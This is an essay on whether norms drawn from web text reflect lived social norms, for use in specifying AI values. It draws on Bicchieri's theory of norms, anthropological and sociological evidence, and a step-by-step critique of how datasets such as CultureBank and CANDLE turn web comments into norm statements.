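# Web text as a stand-in for lived norms in specifying AI values

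## Why developers take norms from the web, and what that assumes

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions from people all over the world, and the companies that build them want the answers to suit local customs. Much of what developers use to learn those customs is text that people have posted online, because asking the members of each society is slow and expensive. Anthropologists have long disputed whether such text shows how people live or only how certain writers portray them, and the dispute is fairly new in AI.

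*Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two answers to a clock manufacturer that asks a model how to market its products in Taiwan. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds the same as a phrase for sending someone off to their death, so a clock makes a bad present. One answer treats the taboo as binding on everyone and advises the firm to avoid any hint of gift-giving. The other mentions the taboo, then splits the market by demographic group because some Taiwanese people take the belief more seriously than others.

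A model working from web pages could easily give the blunter answer, because the taboo is short, odd and easy to repeat, like many of the rules etiquette guides tend to include. People in Taiwan might answer differently. One shopper might recite the rule and then mention a kitchen clock she bought for her sister. Another might think the rule silly and still never bring a clock to a mother-in-law's house. (These shoppers are invented, and Wu and colleagues offer their two answers as illustrations, not as findings from Taiwan.) A *professed norm* is a rule that people state when asked or in writing, whether or not they follow it. A *lived norm* is a rule that members of a group mostly follow in daily life, because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. The manufacturer's sales depend on the lived norm, but a web page may contain only the professed one.

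Researchers who build tests of cultural knowledge know that online material about a culture can be stereotyped. *Macaron* (2026) hired two native speakers for each culture and told them to prefer everyday knowledge to "tourist facts or internet stereotypes".

### How developers specify a model's values

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. That alone gives the model some picture of social life, but Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* that the text can over-represent particular cultures. Developers then have four main ways to steer what the model does: principles they write themselves, people's preferences between answers, worked examples, and text that a search supplies when the model answers.

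The Model Spec of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a good example of who writes the principles for AI models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The version OpenAI released on October 29, 2026 is based on five values. It asks models to be faithful to what people intend, to keep harm low, to be honest and open, to leave people in charge of their own choices, and to show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build products on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits that remain.

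OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, describes more of the procedure. Any employee may comment or propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of the text. Outsiders can send feedback, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. An internal group from across the company's departments approves the final version.

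Most of the provisions are *defaults*, which a user or developer can change. A smaller set of hard rules binds both. In October OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms, and its account of care includes following "relevant social and professional norms". In the first Spec, from 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* had already listed respect for social norms, but under the objective of reflecting well on OpenAI. OpenAI has therefore moved the concern from its own reputation to consideration for the people affected. Either way, an instruction to follow the relevant norms doesn't help the clock manufacturer until someone supplies the norms, and no policy team could write them all out by hand.

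Preference data bring in judgements from outside the company. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people favoured, so nobody has to write a rule. But Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that a rater may choose an answer because it is accurate or reads well, in which case the choice reveals little about the rater's values. If people in Taipei preferred the longer of the two answers about clocks, they might simply have liked the detail.

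Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on examples, each pairing a situation with the output they want. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 610 norm statements (sentences of the form "in X, people should do Y") covering 124 countries and regions. They used an AI model to turn these into 1,290 examples in which someone keeps the norm, breaks it or is about to act. They trained one model on these examples to state the norm at stake, then passed its output to a second model, which wrote the answer. The 610 statements came from PACT, a dataset that builds on two earlier ones. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, trace one of these, CultureAtlas, to Wikipedia-based sources. The training examples therefore seem to come partly from web pages, though they look like a researcher's own.

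Retrieval works without retraining the model. When a question arrives, software searches a database or the open web and adds the passages it finds to the question before the model answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried this with models that are now old and were small even at the time. Asked to pick the most popular sports team in Ethiopia from a list, the Gemini model answered Real Madrid without search. With search, it answered "coffee", which correctly refers to the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. Search raised accuracy across all the questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. The researchers also had nine people from each of ten countries rate stories that Gemini had written about their country. Neither search nor a purpose-built database significantly improved the ratings for cultural awareness.

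A model can also find a norm without knowing whether it applies. Zhang and colleagues tested their answering model on SafeWorld, a set of cultural questions with reference norms attached. Without help, 52.4% of its answers contained at least one claim that matched a reference norm. When the researchers gave it norms retrieved from their own training data, the figure fell to about 50%. When it instead received norms from a model trained to state them, the figure rose to 76.8%. Using that norm-stating model before its special training already gave 72.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from what a larger model had absorbed from its general training text. All these percentages measure agreement with the benchmark's reference norms, so a model still scores for repeating a norm that is wrong about how people live.

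### Why web text is attractive, and what else there is

Pawar and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and found that most research gathers cultural knowledge automatically from Wikipedia and large web archives in order to work at scale. Other projects mine social media, and the methods for turning such text into norm statements vary widely.

Coverage is probably the best reason to take norms from the web. Zhang and colleagues could work with 124 countries and regions because the norm statements already existed. Yao and colleagues, who recruited more than 700 people and questioned them at length, covered China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. *ScopeBench* (2026) combines a survey of native residents of 49 countries with norms from existing datasets. Wide coverage can still be uneven. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that the United States is the subject of about 19% of the entries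 in CultureAtlas and about 25% of those in CultureBank, a collection of cultural descriptions from social media.

Cost is a weaker reason for using web text than it sounds, at least for big companies. For *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), researchers paid people $20 an hour to choose the response that best suited their culture. The average session took 42 minutes, which comes to $14 per person. At that rate, one session each for 150 people in each of 124 countries would cost about $260,000. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a company like OpenAI. But the estimate leaves out translation, screening and staff time, and it assumes that 150 suitable people in every country have signed up with a recruitment site, which is surely false.

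Developers can also search the web in seconds and look for answers to questions nobody foresaw, whereas a survey team has to fix its questions in advance.

The alternatives differ in what they ask of people:

- Surveys put the same fixed questions to a large sample, as the World Values Survey does across many countries.
- In fieldwork, a researcher lives in a community and watches what people do as well as listening to what they say.
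- Participatory elicitation collects norms or judgements directly from members of the community, usually one by one.
- Deliberative elicitation collects judgements after the participants have received information and exchanged reasons.

### Four premises

A developer who uses web text as a stand-in for any of these relies on four premises:

1. Lived norms leave a trace in online text.
2. The people who write resemble the people whose norms the developer wants.
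3. Searching the text, and extracting norms from it, preserves what people wrote.
4. Lived norms are a fit standard for an AI.

The problem with the first premise is that people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows. Pawar and colleagues give the example of *haragei*, or "belly talk", a Japanese way of communicating through unspoken understandings that people build up over decades of dealing with one another. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of cultural competence, seems to allow for this problem. It uses posts mined from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, but it also asked annotators to draw on personal experience "to capture unwritten social cues". A rule that residents readily describe, or that a fieldworker sees them follow, would count against the premise if a careful search in the local language failed to find it. A rule that fills web pages but that nobody follows would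 be nearly as damaging, because someone reading those pages could not tell it from a rule people do follow.

Doubting that the norms people describe online match the ones they live by is easier than testing it. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) notes that a lot of work on norms relies on Reddit, and that an earlier analysis of one Reddit forum, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct in a quarrel, found that it largely matches US values. That might satisfy a developer who wants American norms. In other countries, the people who post online may be richer than their neighbours or may have emigrated years ago. These differences alone don't refute the assumption of a match, because rich and poor Taiwanese may well describe the same rule about giving clocks as gifts. It would count against the assumption if people who never post online, when asked, gave a different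 rule from people who do.

Even when the right person writes a truthful page, its content may not reach the model intact. *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions from many cultures, found that web search brought limited and uneven gains. This was partly because search engines poorly index the local sources that hold less familiar facts, and partly because models failed to fit the evidence they did receive to the question's cultural context. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that their database often returned a passage about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. Extraction can also strip out a qualifier, so that "older people here avoid it" becomes "people here avoid it". Testing the third premise requires comparing the stored norm statement with its source page, and that page with the ones the search passed over. Detail is also lost outside the web. Wu and colleagues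 classed 97.1% of 105 cultural benchmarks as aimed at the majority pattern, and they note that researchers often keep only the most common answer from surveys that recorded the full range of answers.

Even a perfect record of what people in some town do and expect of one another could not establish the fourth premise. Some of them may follow a rule they would like to see dropped, or the rule may serve one group at another's expense. Other rules, such as who at the table eats first, have no obvious application to a machine. The premise would be doubtful if a model did just what local people do and those same people, after thinking it over, judged that it had behaved badly.

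### Informing a model and setting its standard

A developer can use web text to tell a model about norms, or to decide how the model itself should behave. In the Taiwanese case, a model used the first way reports that many people avoid giving clocks and leaves the manufacturer to decide what to do. If the web pages were wrong, the advice is bad, but the manufacturer can check it with a distributor in Taipei. If the developer instead makes the norm a standard for the model's own conduct, the model might decline to write an advertisement for clocks as wedding presents. Only this second use needs the fourth premise. The first use can also work when the other three premises are somewhat weak, provided that the model makes clear where its information came from.

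Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model should not decide for itself what a user truly wants or which future a society should choose, because it would be substituting its own judgement for people's. Mowshowitz adds that the Spec remains the only source of instructions at the highest level of authority. Under that scheme, a norm scraped from a travel forum has no authority of its own. It only informs the model's default on social norms, which a user can override by asking for the wedding advertisement.

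In practice the two uses overlap. Zhang and colleagues open with a user who asks for advice about sunscreen. Given the local norms, the model also recommends suitable clothing, which the user never asked about. A traveller may well find that useful, but someone who grew up there and dislikes the dress code may feel that the model has taken a side.

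## Lived norms, professed norms and expectations

Anyone looking for traces of lived norms in online text first needs to know what would count as a trace. A post can describe what its writer does, what the neighbours do, what the neighbours would think or what the law requires, and these may all differ. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms distinguishes between them.

### What makes a rule a social norm

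Imagine a town where people apply to a municipal office for building permits. The clerks are slow, but an applicant who slips a banknote into the file gets a permit within a week. If nobody paid, the clerks would have no reason to dawdle and everyone would be better off, yet each applicant gains by paying. Now suppose the town has an informal rule against paying. On the definition that Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, proposes, this rule is a social norm if enough of the townspeople meet four conditions:

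- They know the rule and know that it applies to permits.
- They expect enough other applicants to keep it. Bicchieri calls this an *empirical expectation*, because it usually comes from watching what people do.
- They believe that enough other people expect them to keep it, which is a *normative expectation*. That belief is sufficient for some people, while others must also think that a breach might bring gossip or worse.
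- They prefer to keep the rule as long as those expectations hold. This is a *conditional preference*.

In *Game-theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso define the two expectations as a belief about what people will do and a belief about what people think ought to be done. Bicchieri keeps both in her later book *Norms in the Wild*, on how to diagnose, measure and change norms.

A social norm differs from a personal moral rule mainly in that people prefer to follow it only if others do. An applicant who would refuse to pay a bribe even if the whole town paid has a moral rule of her own. An applicant who refuses only while others refuse is following a social norm, and she would probably start paying if she came to believe that everyone else did. To tell the two apart, a researcher can ask each of them what she would do if everyone else paid. The answer may surprise the person who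 gives it, because people mostly follow norms without thinking about them.

"Enough" is deliberately vague, since each person has her own threshold. A norm in Bicchieri's sense can exist even when nobody follows it, if many people would keep the rule but doubt that others will. Lived norms are narrower, because people mostly follow them. They are also broader, because they include conventions, which people have little reason to break once others keep them. Bicchieri treats rules of etiquette as conventions, and the Taiwanese taboo on giving clocks may be one too. Conventions also rest on expectations, so the distinction between conventions and Bicchieri's norms matters little for judging web text.

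The same office illustrates how a norm differs from a habit, a law, a personal value and a stereotype. An applicant who has never paid a bribe because it never occurred to her has a habit, which doesn't depend on what others do. The statute against bribing officials is a law, backed by courts and fixed penalties, even if half the applicants ignore it. An applicant's conviction that bribery is wrong is a personal value, and she may hold it sincerely and still pay. Bicchieri describes a culture in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. She doubts that anyone could predict who would pay from their private views alone. "They're all corrupt over there" is a stereotype, which an outsider can hold without knowing what applicants expect of one another.

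The sentence "people in this town should not bribe officials" could accurately describe both the law and what most residents believe is right, even if half the files submitted to officials contain a cash bribe.

Watching the office wouldn't settle the matter either, because an observer who sees no money change hands can't tell whether the applicants are following a rule or have no money. Bicchieri gives another example from Colin Turnbull's much-disputed 1972 study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he lived among them. Turnbull reported that they mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. Someone counting returned favours would have found very few, yet the rule that favours must be returned explains why people made their repairs at night.

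### A rule and its breaches in the Trobriand Islands

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski lived in villages in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, during the First World War. Trobrianders belonged to their mothers' clans, and a rule of *exogamy* forbade sex or marriage within the clan. A man called every woman of his clan "sister". In *Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (Malinowski, 1926), he reports that everyone would give the same answer if asked about the rule. People expressed horror at the idea of breaking it, and believed that sores, disease and even death might follow.

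A few months into Malinowski's fieldwork, a boy of about sixteen named Kima'i died. People told Malinowski that the boy had fallen from a palm tree. He learned only much later that Kima'i had been having an affair with his mother's sister's daughter, who belonged to his own clan. The village had known about it, disapproved, and done nothing. Then the girl's rejected suitor threatened Kima'i with sorcery, and when that had little effect, he accused him of incest one evening in front of everyone. The next morning Kima'i put on festive dress, explained himself to the village, hinted at who had driven him to it, and killed himself. The suitor was badly hurt in the fight that followed.

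When Malinowski asked further, he found that affairs within the clan were fairly common. If a couple were discreet and nobody made trouble, people gossiped but did nothing more. Most of his informants admitted to such affairs, or to adultery, and boasted of them. The islanders had a system of magic, with spells over water, herbs and stones, to undo the illness that incest was supposed to cause. How serious the offence was also depended on how closely the woman was related. Incest with a sister was almost unthinkable, an affair with a first cousin on the mother's side was very serious, and one with a distant clanswoman was a minor matter. Marriages within a clan were much rarer than affairs, and Malinowski knew of only two or three.

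"No sex within the clan" was therefore the professed norm. It led people to hide their affairs, and a public accusation of breaking it could destroy someone. But a newcomer who had learned only that sentence would have expected uproar over an affair that everyone quietly knew about, and would not have known how dangerous it was to mention the affair in public. The lived norm covered how closely a couple were related, whether they were having an affair or marrying, how discreet they had to be around their neighbours, and what a third party could say in public. Custom shaped how people broke the rule as much as it shaped the rule itself. Malinowski ended the book by writing that the real problem is "how the rules become adapted to life".

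Bicchieri's terms help explain why the accusation mattered so much even though it told the village almost nothing new. Before it, each villager could ignore the affair and expect the others to do the same. Afterwards, each probably expected the others to condemn the affair and to notice anyone who didn't. This is an interpretation, but it fits a second case in the book. A young woman named Bomawaku loved a man of her own clan, and she killed herself after her official suitor insulted her in public. Malinowski thought that the conflict between love and taboo would never have led her to suicide without the insult. An eyewitness told him this old story after being reminded of it by Kima'i's death, so that death may have influenced the telling.

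Another reason for caution is that Malinowski was arguing against a common view that "savages" obeyed custom automatically, and the case suited his argument very well. Men's boasts about affairs are also talk rather than observed behavior, and men exaggerate. But he had many other well-attested cases, and it is hard to see why people would maintain a remedy for incest that nobody needed.

His Melanesian friends had the same difficulty with Europeans. Missionaries had preached brotherly love to them and officials had forbidden fighting, but then traders told them how many men white people were killing in a day in the Great War. The islanders decided that white people must be lying, though they couldn't tell whether the lie was in the sermons or the war stories.

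### How far statements predict conduct

*Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) gave the name *attitudinal fallacy* to the mistake of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it. Its best-known example comes from the sociologist Richard LaPiere, who travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple in the early 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was open and common. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. About six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask the proprietors whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 who replied, 92% said no.

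LaPiere's study has obvious flaws. About half the proprietors never answered. The person who opened the letter may not have been the clerk who had served the couple. And the letter asked about a race in general, while the clerk had met two particular people travelling with a white American. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread the result. They define a true attitude as a tendency to act, so they think LaPiere exposed a gap between that attitude and what a questionnaire measures. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) points out that the study can't be run again. These objections shouldn't much reassure someone who collects norms from text, because the proprietors' letters were text and were a terrible guide to what happened at the front desk.

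In a more recent study with a tighter design, the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian sent job applicants to employers and also surveyed employers about a hypothetical applicant. Jerolmack and Khan report that the survey responses implied a callback rate of 61.7% for black applicants with a criminal record. When such men actually applied, employers called them back 14.7% of the time.

Because the proprietors sounded harsher than they were and the employers sounded kinder, a developer can't correct for the difference by assuming that people always exaggerate their tolerance or always understate it. In both cases, though, people may have given the answer that was respectable at the time. Jerolmack and Khan describe a small town in Kansas, studied in the 1950s, whose residents publicly agreed that drinking was wrong and voted to keep the town officially dry. Many of them drank moderately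 at home. The sociologist who studied them thought that the public statement expressed their loyalty to the community and wasn't a lie.

People can misreport what they do because they misremember it, even when they have no reputation to protect. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviewed research that compared people's reports with records or direct observation, including seven experiments by three of its four authors. One experiment studied deaf people in the Washington area who typed to each other by teletype. Each ranked the others by how often they communicated with them, and 25 of them then logged their messages for three weeks. The person a participant contacted most was among the top four in that participant's ranking only 52% of the time. Across the seven experiments, people could recall or predict less than half of their communications.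 The review concluded that about half of what informants report "is probably incorrect in some way".

That figure shouldn't be applied to norms. Most of these studies asked for details that people have little reason to remember, such as whom they had talked to or how many days of sick leave they had taken. It's much easier to know that one mustn't give a clock than to list the presents one gave last year. It also matters whether the facts are public. In one study, the leaders of rural Mexican communities agreed, accurately, on when electricity had arrived, but they agreed very little on what share of people ate eggs. Norms about what people do at home are closer to the second case, because they are less public.

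The direction of the mistakes is more useful than their number. One study that Bernard and colleagues describe compared Americans' reports of voting in the 1976 presidential election with official records. Of 1,417 people who had registered and voted, only 27 denied having voted. Of 736 who had done neither, 217 claimed to have voted. Most of the false reports matched what a good citizen is supposed to do. In another study, researchers asked people leaving restaurants that had no waiters what the waiters and waitresses had been wearing. The diners agreed more about the waiters than about the waitresses. They seem to have described what waiters usually wear, though Bernard and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

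A false report of conduct can be decent evidence of a norm. If many people on a forum falsely claimed to have voted, a reader would overestimate turnout but correctly infer that voting is considered respectable.

### Agreement between informants

If single informants are unreliable, comparing many of them should help. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a mathematical model that estimates, from informants' answers alone, both the right answers to a set of questions and how much each informant knows.

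Suppose two informants answer a set of true-or-false questions. One knows a share *D*₁ of the answers, the other knows a share *D*₂, and both toss a coin for the rest. If they answer independently and the questions are equally hard, they can be expected to agree on a share (1 + *D*₁*D*₂)/2 of the questions. Two people who each know 80% of the answers will agree on about 82% of the questions, while two who know nothing will agree on about half. With three or more informants, the researcher can use the rates of agreement to estimate how much each one knows, and then give the better-informed people more weight.

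The cultural consensus model is a clever way to find out who knows a culture's shared answers, but those answers may be professed norms rather than lived ones. Trobrianders asked whether a man may sleep with a clanswoman would all have said no, and would all have scored as experts. The model also requires informants to answer independently, but people who write web pages often copy from one another.

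### What talk can still show

Defenders of interviews and surveys replied to Jerolmack and Khan at once. Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, think that whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow a question. They use interviews mainly to learn how people classify one another, what ideals they hold and how they draw lines between groups. Some conduct, such as condom use, is also very hard to observe, so a cautious interview may be the best evidence available. Observation alone also doesn't show why people acted as they did. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, summarises another point from the replies, that talk is itself a kind of action. Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem*, suggested ways to moderate the critique. *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014) has a subtitle that calls for many methods.

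The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Jerolmack and Khan accept that a survey can describe a whole population, which fieldwork in one place can't. They also accept that some statements predict conduct well. In studies of voting, the correlation between what people say and do runs as high as 0.85. But they reject treating talk as a proxy for action without evidence that it predicts action.

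Where norms are concerned, I think the defenders are right about something important, because a norm consists partly of beliefs.

A fieldworker could count banknotes in the permit office all day without learning what applicants thought their neighbours would say. To learn that, the fieldworker would have to ask them, overhear them or read what they write. Text is weak evidence of what people do, but better evidence of what they expect of one another.

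### When people misjudge their neighbours

Sincere expectations can be wrong. Bicchieri cites a survey of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Either the landlords misjudged one another or some overstated their own willingness to rent, and the survey alone doesn't show which.

Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where people privately share a view, each thinks few others hold it, and everyone behaves in public as if they held the opposite. Bicchieri's example is a community where most women dislike wearing the veil but don't know that others do too. Each woman sees the rest wearing it, takes this as a sign of religious conviction, and concludes that they expect the same of her. By wearing it herself, she gives the others the same impression.

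The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested for something similar in Saudi Arabia, in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). They asked young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and had them guess how the other men in the room had answered. The great majority were in favour, and most guessed too low. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the true level of support. Those men were more likely than the rest to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. Unlike the landlord survey, this study measured behaviour as well as opinions, and because the group was chosen at random, the correction probably caused the difference. However, the study covered only young husbands, not the fathers, mothers-in-law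 and employers whose disapproval might also keep a woman at home.

If one of these men had written online, before the experiment, that people in Riyadh don't approve of wives working, he would have been honest but wrong about what the other husbands thought. His post would still have described an expectation that held some husbands back. A thousand similar posts wouldn't have corrected the mistake if all the writers had judged their neighbours by the same public silence. An anonymous poll would have revealed the private support, but someone who read only the poll might have underestimated how reluctant husbands were to act on it.

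### What a norm statement leaves out

For the first premise to hold, then, online text has to reveal either what people do or what they expect of one another. It is not enough for the text to mention a rule. Five people from the imaginary town might post about the permit office, and each post would support a different conclusion:

| Post | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
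| "I've never paid a clerk." | The writer's own conduct, if true | Whether anyone else pays |
| "Nobody here pays." | An empirical expectation | Whether anyone would mind if you did |
| "People would talk about you for years." | A normative expectation | Whether people pay in secret |
| "Paying is wrong." | A personal value | What the neighbours do or think |
| "Paying is a crime." | A law | Whether anyone obeys it |

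Any of the five could end up in a dataset as "In this town, people should not pay clerks". A norm statement in that form doesn't specify whose expectation it records, how many people comply or what happens to those who don't. Some researchers collect people's own views separately from their beliefs about their community's views. Some posts are themselves conduct, as when strangers scold someone for breaking a rule, and these may reveal an expectation that no one describes.

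Most norm statements lack such detail, so a reader can't tell from the sentence whether a norm is lived or professed. The Trobriand rule could be stated in the usual form in one line, and Malinowski's informants would all have endorsed it. A newcomer who read that line wouldn't learn to avoid repeating a neighbour's secret in public.

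## How web text becomes a norm statement in a dataset

Several programs have usually processed a piece of web text before it becomes a norm statement in a dataset. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a good example because its makers published their prompts, their error rates and a count of what remained after each step. They objected that earlier collections relied on formal sources such as Wikipedia and stated customs too flatly. They wanted people's own stories, including the disagreements, so they collected them from TikTok and later from Reddit.

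This project used language models that are very old. A current model would make fewer mistakes at every step, but it couldn't recover information that the design discards. Researchers are also still using what this project and two similar ones produced.

### Finding the comments

Shi and colleagues used TikTok's interface for researchers to collect 34,000 posts and 720,000 English comments, dating from May 2019 to August 2023, by searching for the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock. People who use these tags have usually noticed a contrast between two places, so the search favours travellers, migrants and the people who reply to them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the collection probably overstates striking differences and understates ordinary life, because people often post about things that surprised them. The restriction to English, which the researchers attribute to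 the open models of the time, also excluded whatever people wrote to their neighbours in other languages.

Many comments under such posts have nothing to do with culture. To filter them out, the researchers trained a small classifier on 280 hand-labelled comments, and it kept about 400,000 of the 720,000. It correctly classified 79 of 100 comments it hadn't seen. That figure counts both irrelevant comments it kept and relevant ones it dropped as errors. A later step could still discard a comment about the poster's haircut that the classifier had kept, but it couldn't recover a dropped comment in which a resident described what happens when a guest refuses food.

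### Filling in a form

Next, the language model Llama-2-70B used each comment and the description of the video to record the cultural group, the setting, who did what to whom, how the people were related and what the behaviour was for. It also recorded, as a 1 or a 0, whether the comment presented the behaviour as a norm.

Human graders found that the extractor filled in the fields correctly 82% of the time on a test set of 240 examples. A useful record needs several correct fields. If a record depended on four fields and the mistakes were independent, all four would be right only about 45% of the time (0.82⁴). Mistakes probably cluster in the more confusing comments, so the real share of useful records should be higher.

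The form had no field for information about the writer. A waiter in Tokyo and an American on holiday could both write that nobody tips in Japan, and their records would look the same, because "cultural group" meant the group being described, not the writer's. Shi and colleagues recommend that future datasets record whose perspective each description comes from. Their records did include the date, and each finished entry gives a range of years. Places and conditions were recorded only if the comment or the video's description mentioned them, and people often leave them out when replying to a video that everyone in the conversation has just watched.

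The model received the description of the video, but not the video itself or the comment that someone was answering. A sarcastic reply could therefore look just like a sincere one, and the model had little chance of detecting the irony.

The prompt also limited extraction to practices that set a group apart, excluding those common to many cultures. This makes sense for a collection of cultural differences but is a strange filter for lived norms, since many of the rules people follow every day are much the same elsewhere. People in Oslo and Osaka presumably both disapprove of pushing an old man aside to get on a bus, but a model that followed the prompt would not record this norm for either city.

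### Grouping the records and scoring agreement

Hundreds of people may make the same point in different words, so software grouped similar records, first by cultural group and then by content, and threw out every cluster with fewer than five records. About 13,000 clusters remained. The minimum of five protects against one person's invention, but it also removes anything that only three people mentioned. The clusters weren't very distinct. They averaged 0.14 on a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1, where values near zero mean that clusters overlap.

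Opposite statements, such as "Japanese people tip" and "Japanese people don't tip", could also land in different clusters, so their scores would not be combined. The researchers describe an optional step that rewrites negative statements as positive ones and flips the score. "Japanese people don't tip", scored 1, becomes "Japanese people tip", scored 0. Each cluster then gets an *agreement* level, the average of its ones and zeros, rounded to one decimal place.

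Suppose six people comment on a video about presents in Taiwan, and their comments form a cluster under the description "people in Taiwan give clocks as presents". (The comments are invented.)

- A woman in Taipei: "We'd never do this." Score: 0.
- A man in Taipei: "Bought my mum one last year, she loves it." Score: 1.
- A student in California: "My Taiwanese grandmother would throw it out." Score: 0.
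- An American teacher: "I did this once. Never again." Score: 0.
- A German tourist: "The guidebook told us not to." Score: 0.
- A man in Kaohsiung: "Great idea, give one to your mother-in-law." Score: 1.

The scores add up to 2, and dividing by 6 gives an agreement level of 0.33, which rounds to 0.3. But the last comment is a joke, and if the model had scored it correctly, the level would have been 1 divided by 6, which rounds to 0.2. The level for the two people in Taipei alone would be 0.5.

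The number measures the share of comments in the cluster that the model marked as supporting the description, not the share of Taiwanese people who give clocks or the share who would mind receiving one. If fifty more tourists had read the same guidebook and said so, the number would have fallen close to zero without anyone in Taiwan changing their behaviour.

It's also unclear what a zero means. Shi and colleagues explain it as disagreement with the cultural information in the record, but their prompt told the model to enter 1 for a norm and 0 for a taboo. The Taipei woman's zero is about what people do (an empirical expectation), while the grandmother's reaction is about what people would think of it (a normative expectation). One published entry records that tipping is not common or expected in Australia, with an agreement level of 0.5. Perhaps half the commenters thought Australians do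 tip, or comments for and against tipping were grouped in one cluster but scored in different directions.

The score is still better than having none, because a collection that stores only unqualified sentences has no record of the man who bought his mother a clock.

### From clusters to training text

Another language model summarised each cluster in a single record. Its instructions were to include "only the dominating opinion" where comments conflicted, so the record omitted dissenting views and showed only through its agreement level that there had been any. Human graders gave the summaries 89.7% for fidelity to the source comments.

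Some of the results are odd. According to one CultureBank entry, customers in Japanese restaurants customarily try to tip the staff, although Japanese people consider this rude or unnecessary, and the staff return the money or politely refuse it. This describes tourists quite well but gets the Japanese custom backwards. The comments behind the entry may have come from foreigners who had tried to tip, or the rewriting of negatives may have reversed the statement "Japanese people don't tip".

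The researchers then removed offensive entries using an automatic tool that scores text in categories such as toxicity, insults and threats. They dropped any entry that scored above 0.2 in any category. A second classifier and a list of keywords flagged other controversial entries for people to check by hand. About 12,000 of the 13,000 entries remained. Developers have good reasons to keep abuse out of training data, but this step probably also removed some accurate descriptions of norms, because people seldom discuss norms about sex, caste or insults in polite language.

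Four annotators examined 200 of the remaining entries. They judged 98.5% well formatted, 84.5% meaningful (offering some specific insight into a culture), and 93.3% *traceable* (they could find related information on the internet). Shi and colleagues chose traceability over factual accuracy because the comments were personal reports, which are hard to verify. That is a fair reason, but a false belief passes the test if enough travel sites repeat it, and a real practice fails if nobody else has written about it. The entry about tipping in Japan could well have passed this test.

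Finally, the researchers turned the entries into training examples. An OpenAI model rewrote each entry as a short paragraph. It was instructed to express the agreement level in words such as "a significant portion of the sampled population" and not to overgeneralise, so the first round of training included these hedges. For the second round, the researchers had a model answer 2,000 questions from imaginary clients, such as a traveller planning a trip. They gave the model the relevant CultureBank entry and told it to use the entry without stating where the insight came from.

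A model that learns from those answers will tend to give advice in the voice of an experienced consultant. Someone who asks it about giving clocks as presents can't tell that its advice is based on six comments, including one joke.

### A web crawl and an encyclopedia

Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues built CANDLE and ran it over 365 million English web pages (*Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, 2022). To collect statements about food in 196 countries, the system started with 8 billion sentences. It found 300 million that mentioned a country, kept 13 million that read as general statements, and classed 769,000 of those as being about food. After grouping and ranking, it had roughly 8,800 clusters.

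CANDLE differs from CultureBank mainly in that it discarded personal stories. Its rules keep "Germans like their currywurst" and discard "I visited Germany to eat currywurst", which loses little. But the same kind of rule would discard "my aunt didn't speak to me for a week after I brought her a clock", which contains a speaker, an action and a penalty, while keeping "Taiwanese people don't give clocks", which contains none of these.

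CANDLE then ranked the clusters by how interesting they were, based partly on how far a statement set one country apart from the others. Nguyen and colleagues compare CANDLE's entries on Chinese clothing with sentences generated by the language model GPT-3. CANDLE's entries cover brides in red, mourners in white, opera costumes and the ancient emperors' monopoly on yellow. GPT-3's sentences are about Chinese people liking jeans and T-shirts and wearing coats in winter. The researchers count this against GPT-3, and they're right if the aim is to learn what is distinctive about China, but GPT-3's sentences are a better guide to what people there wear to work.

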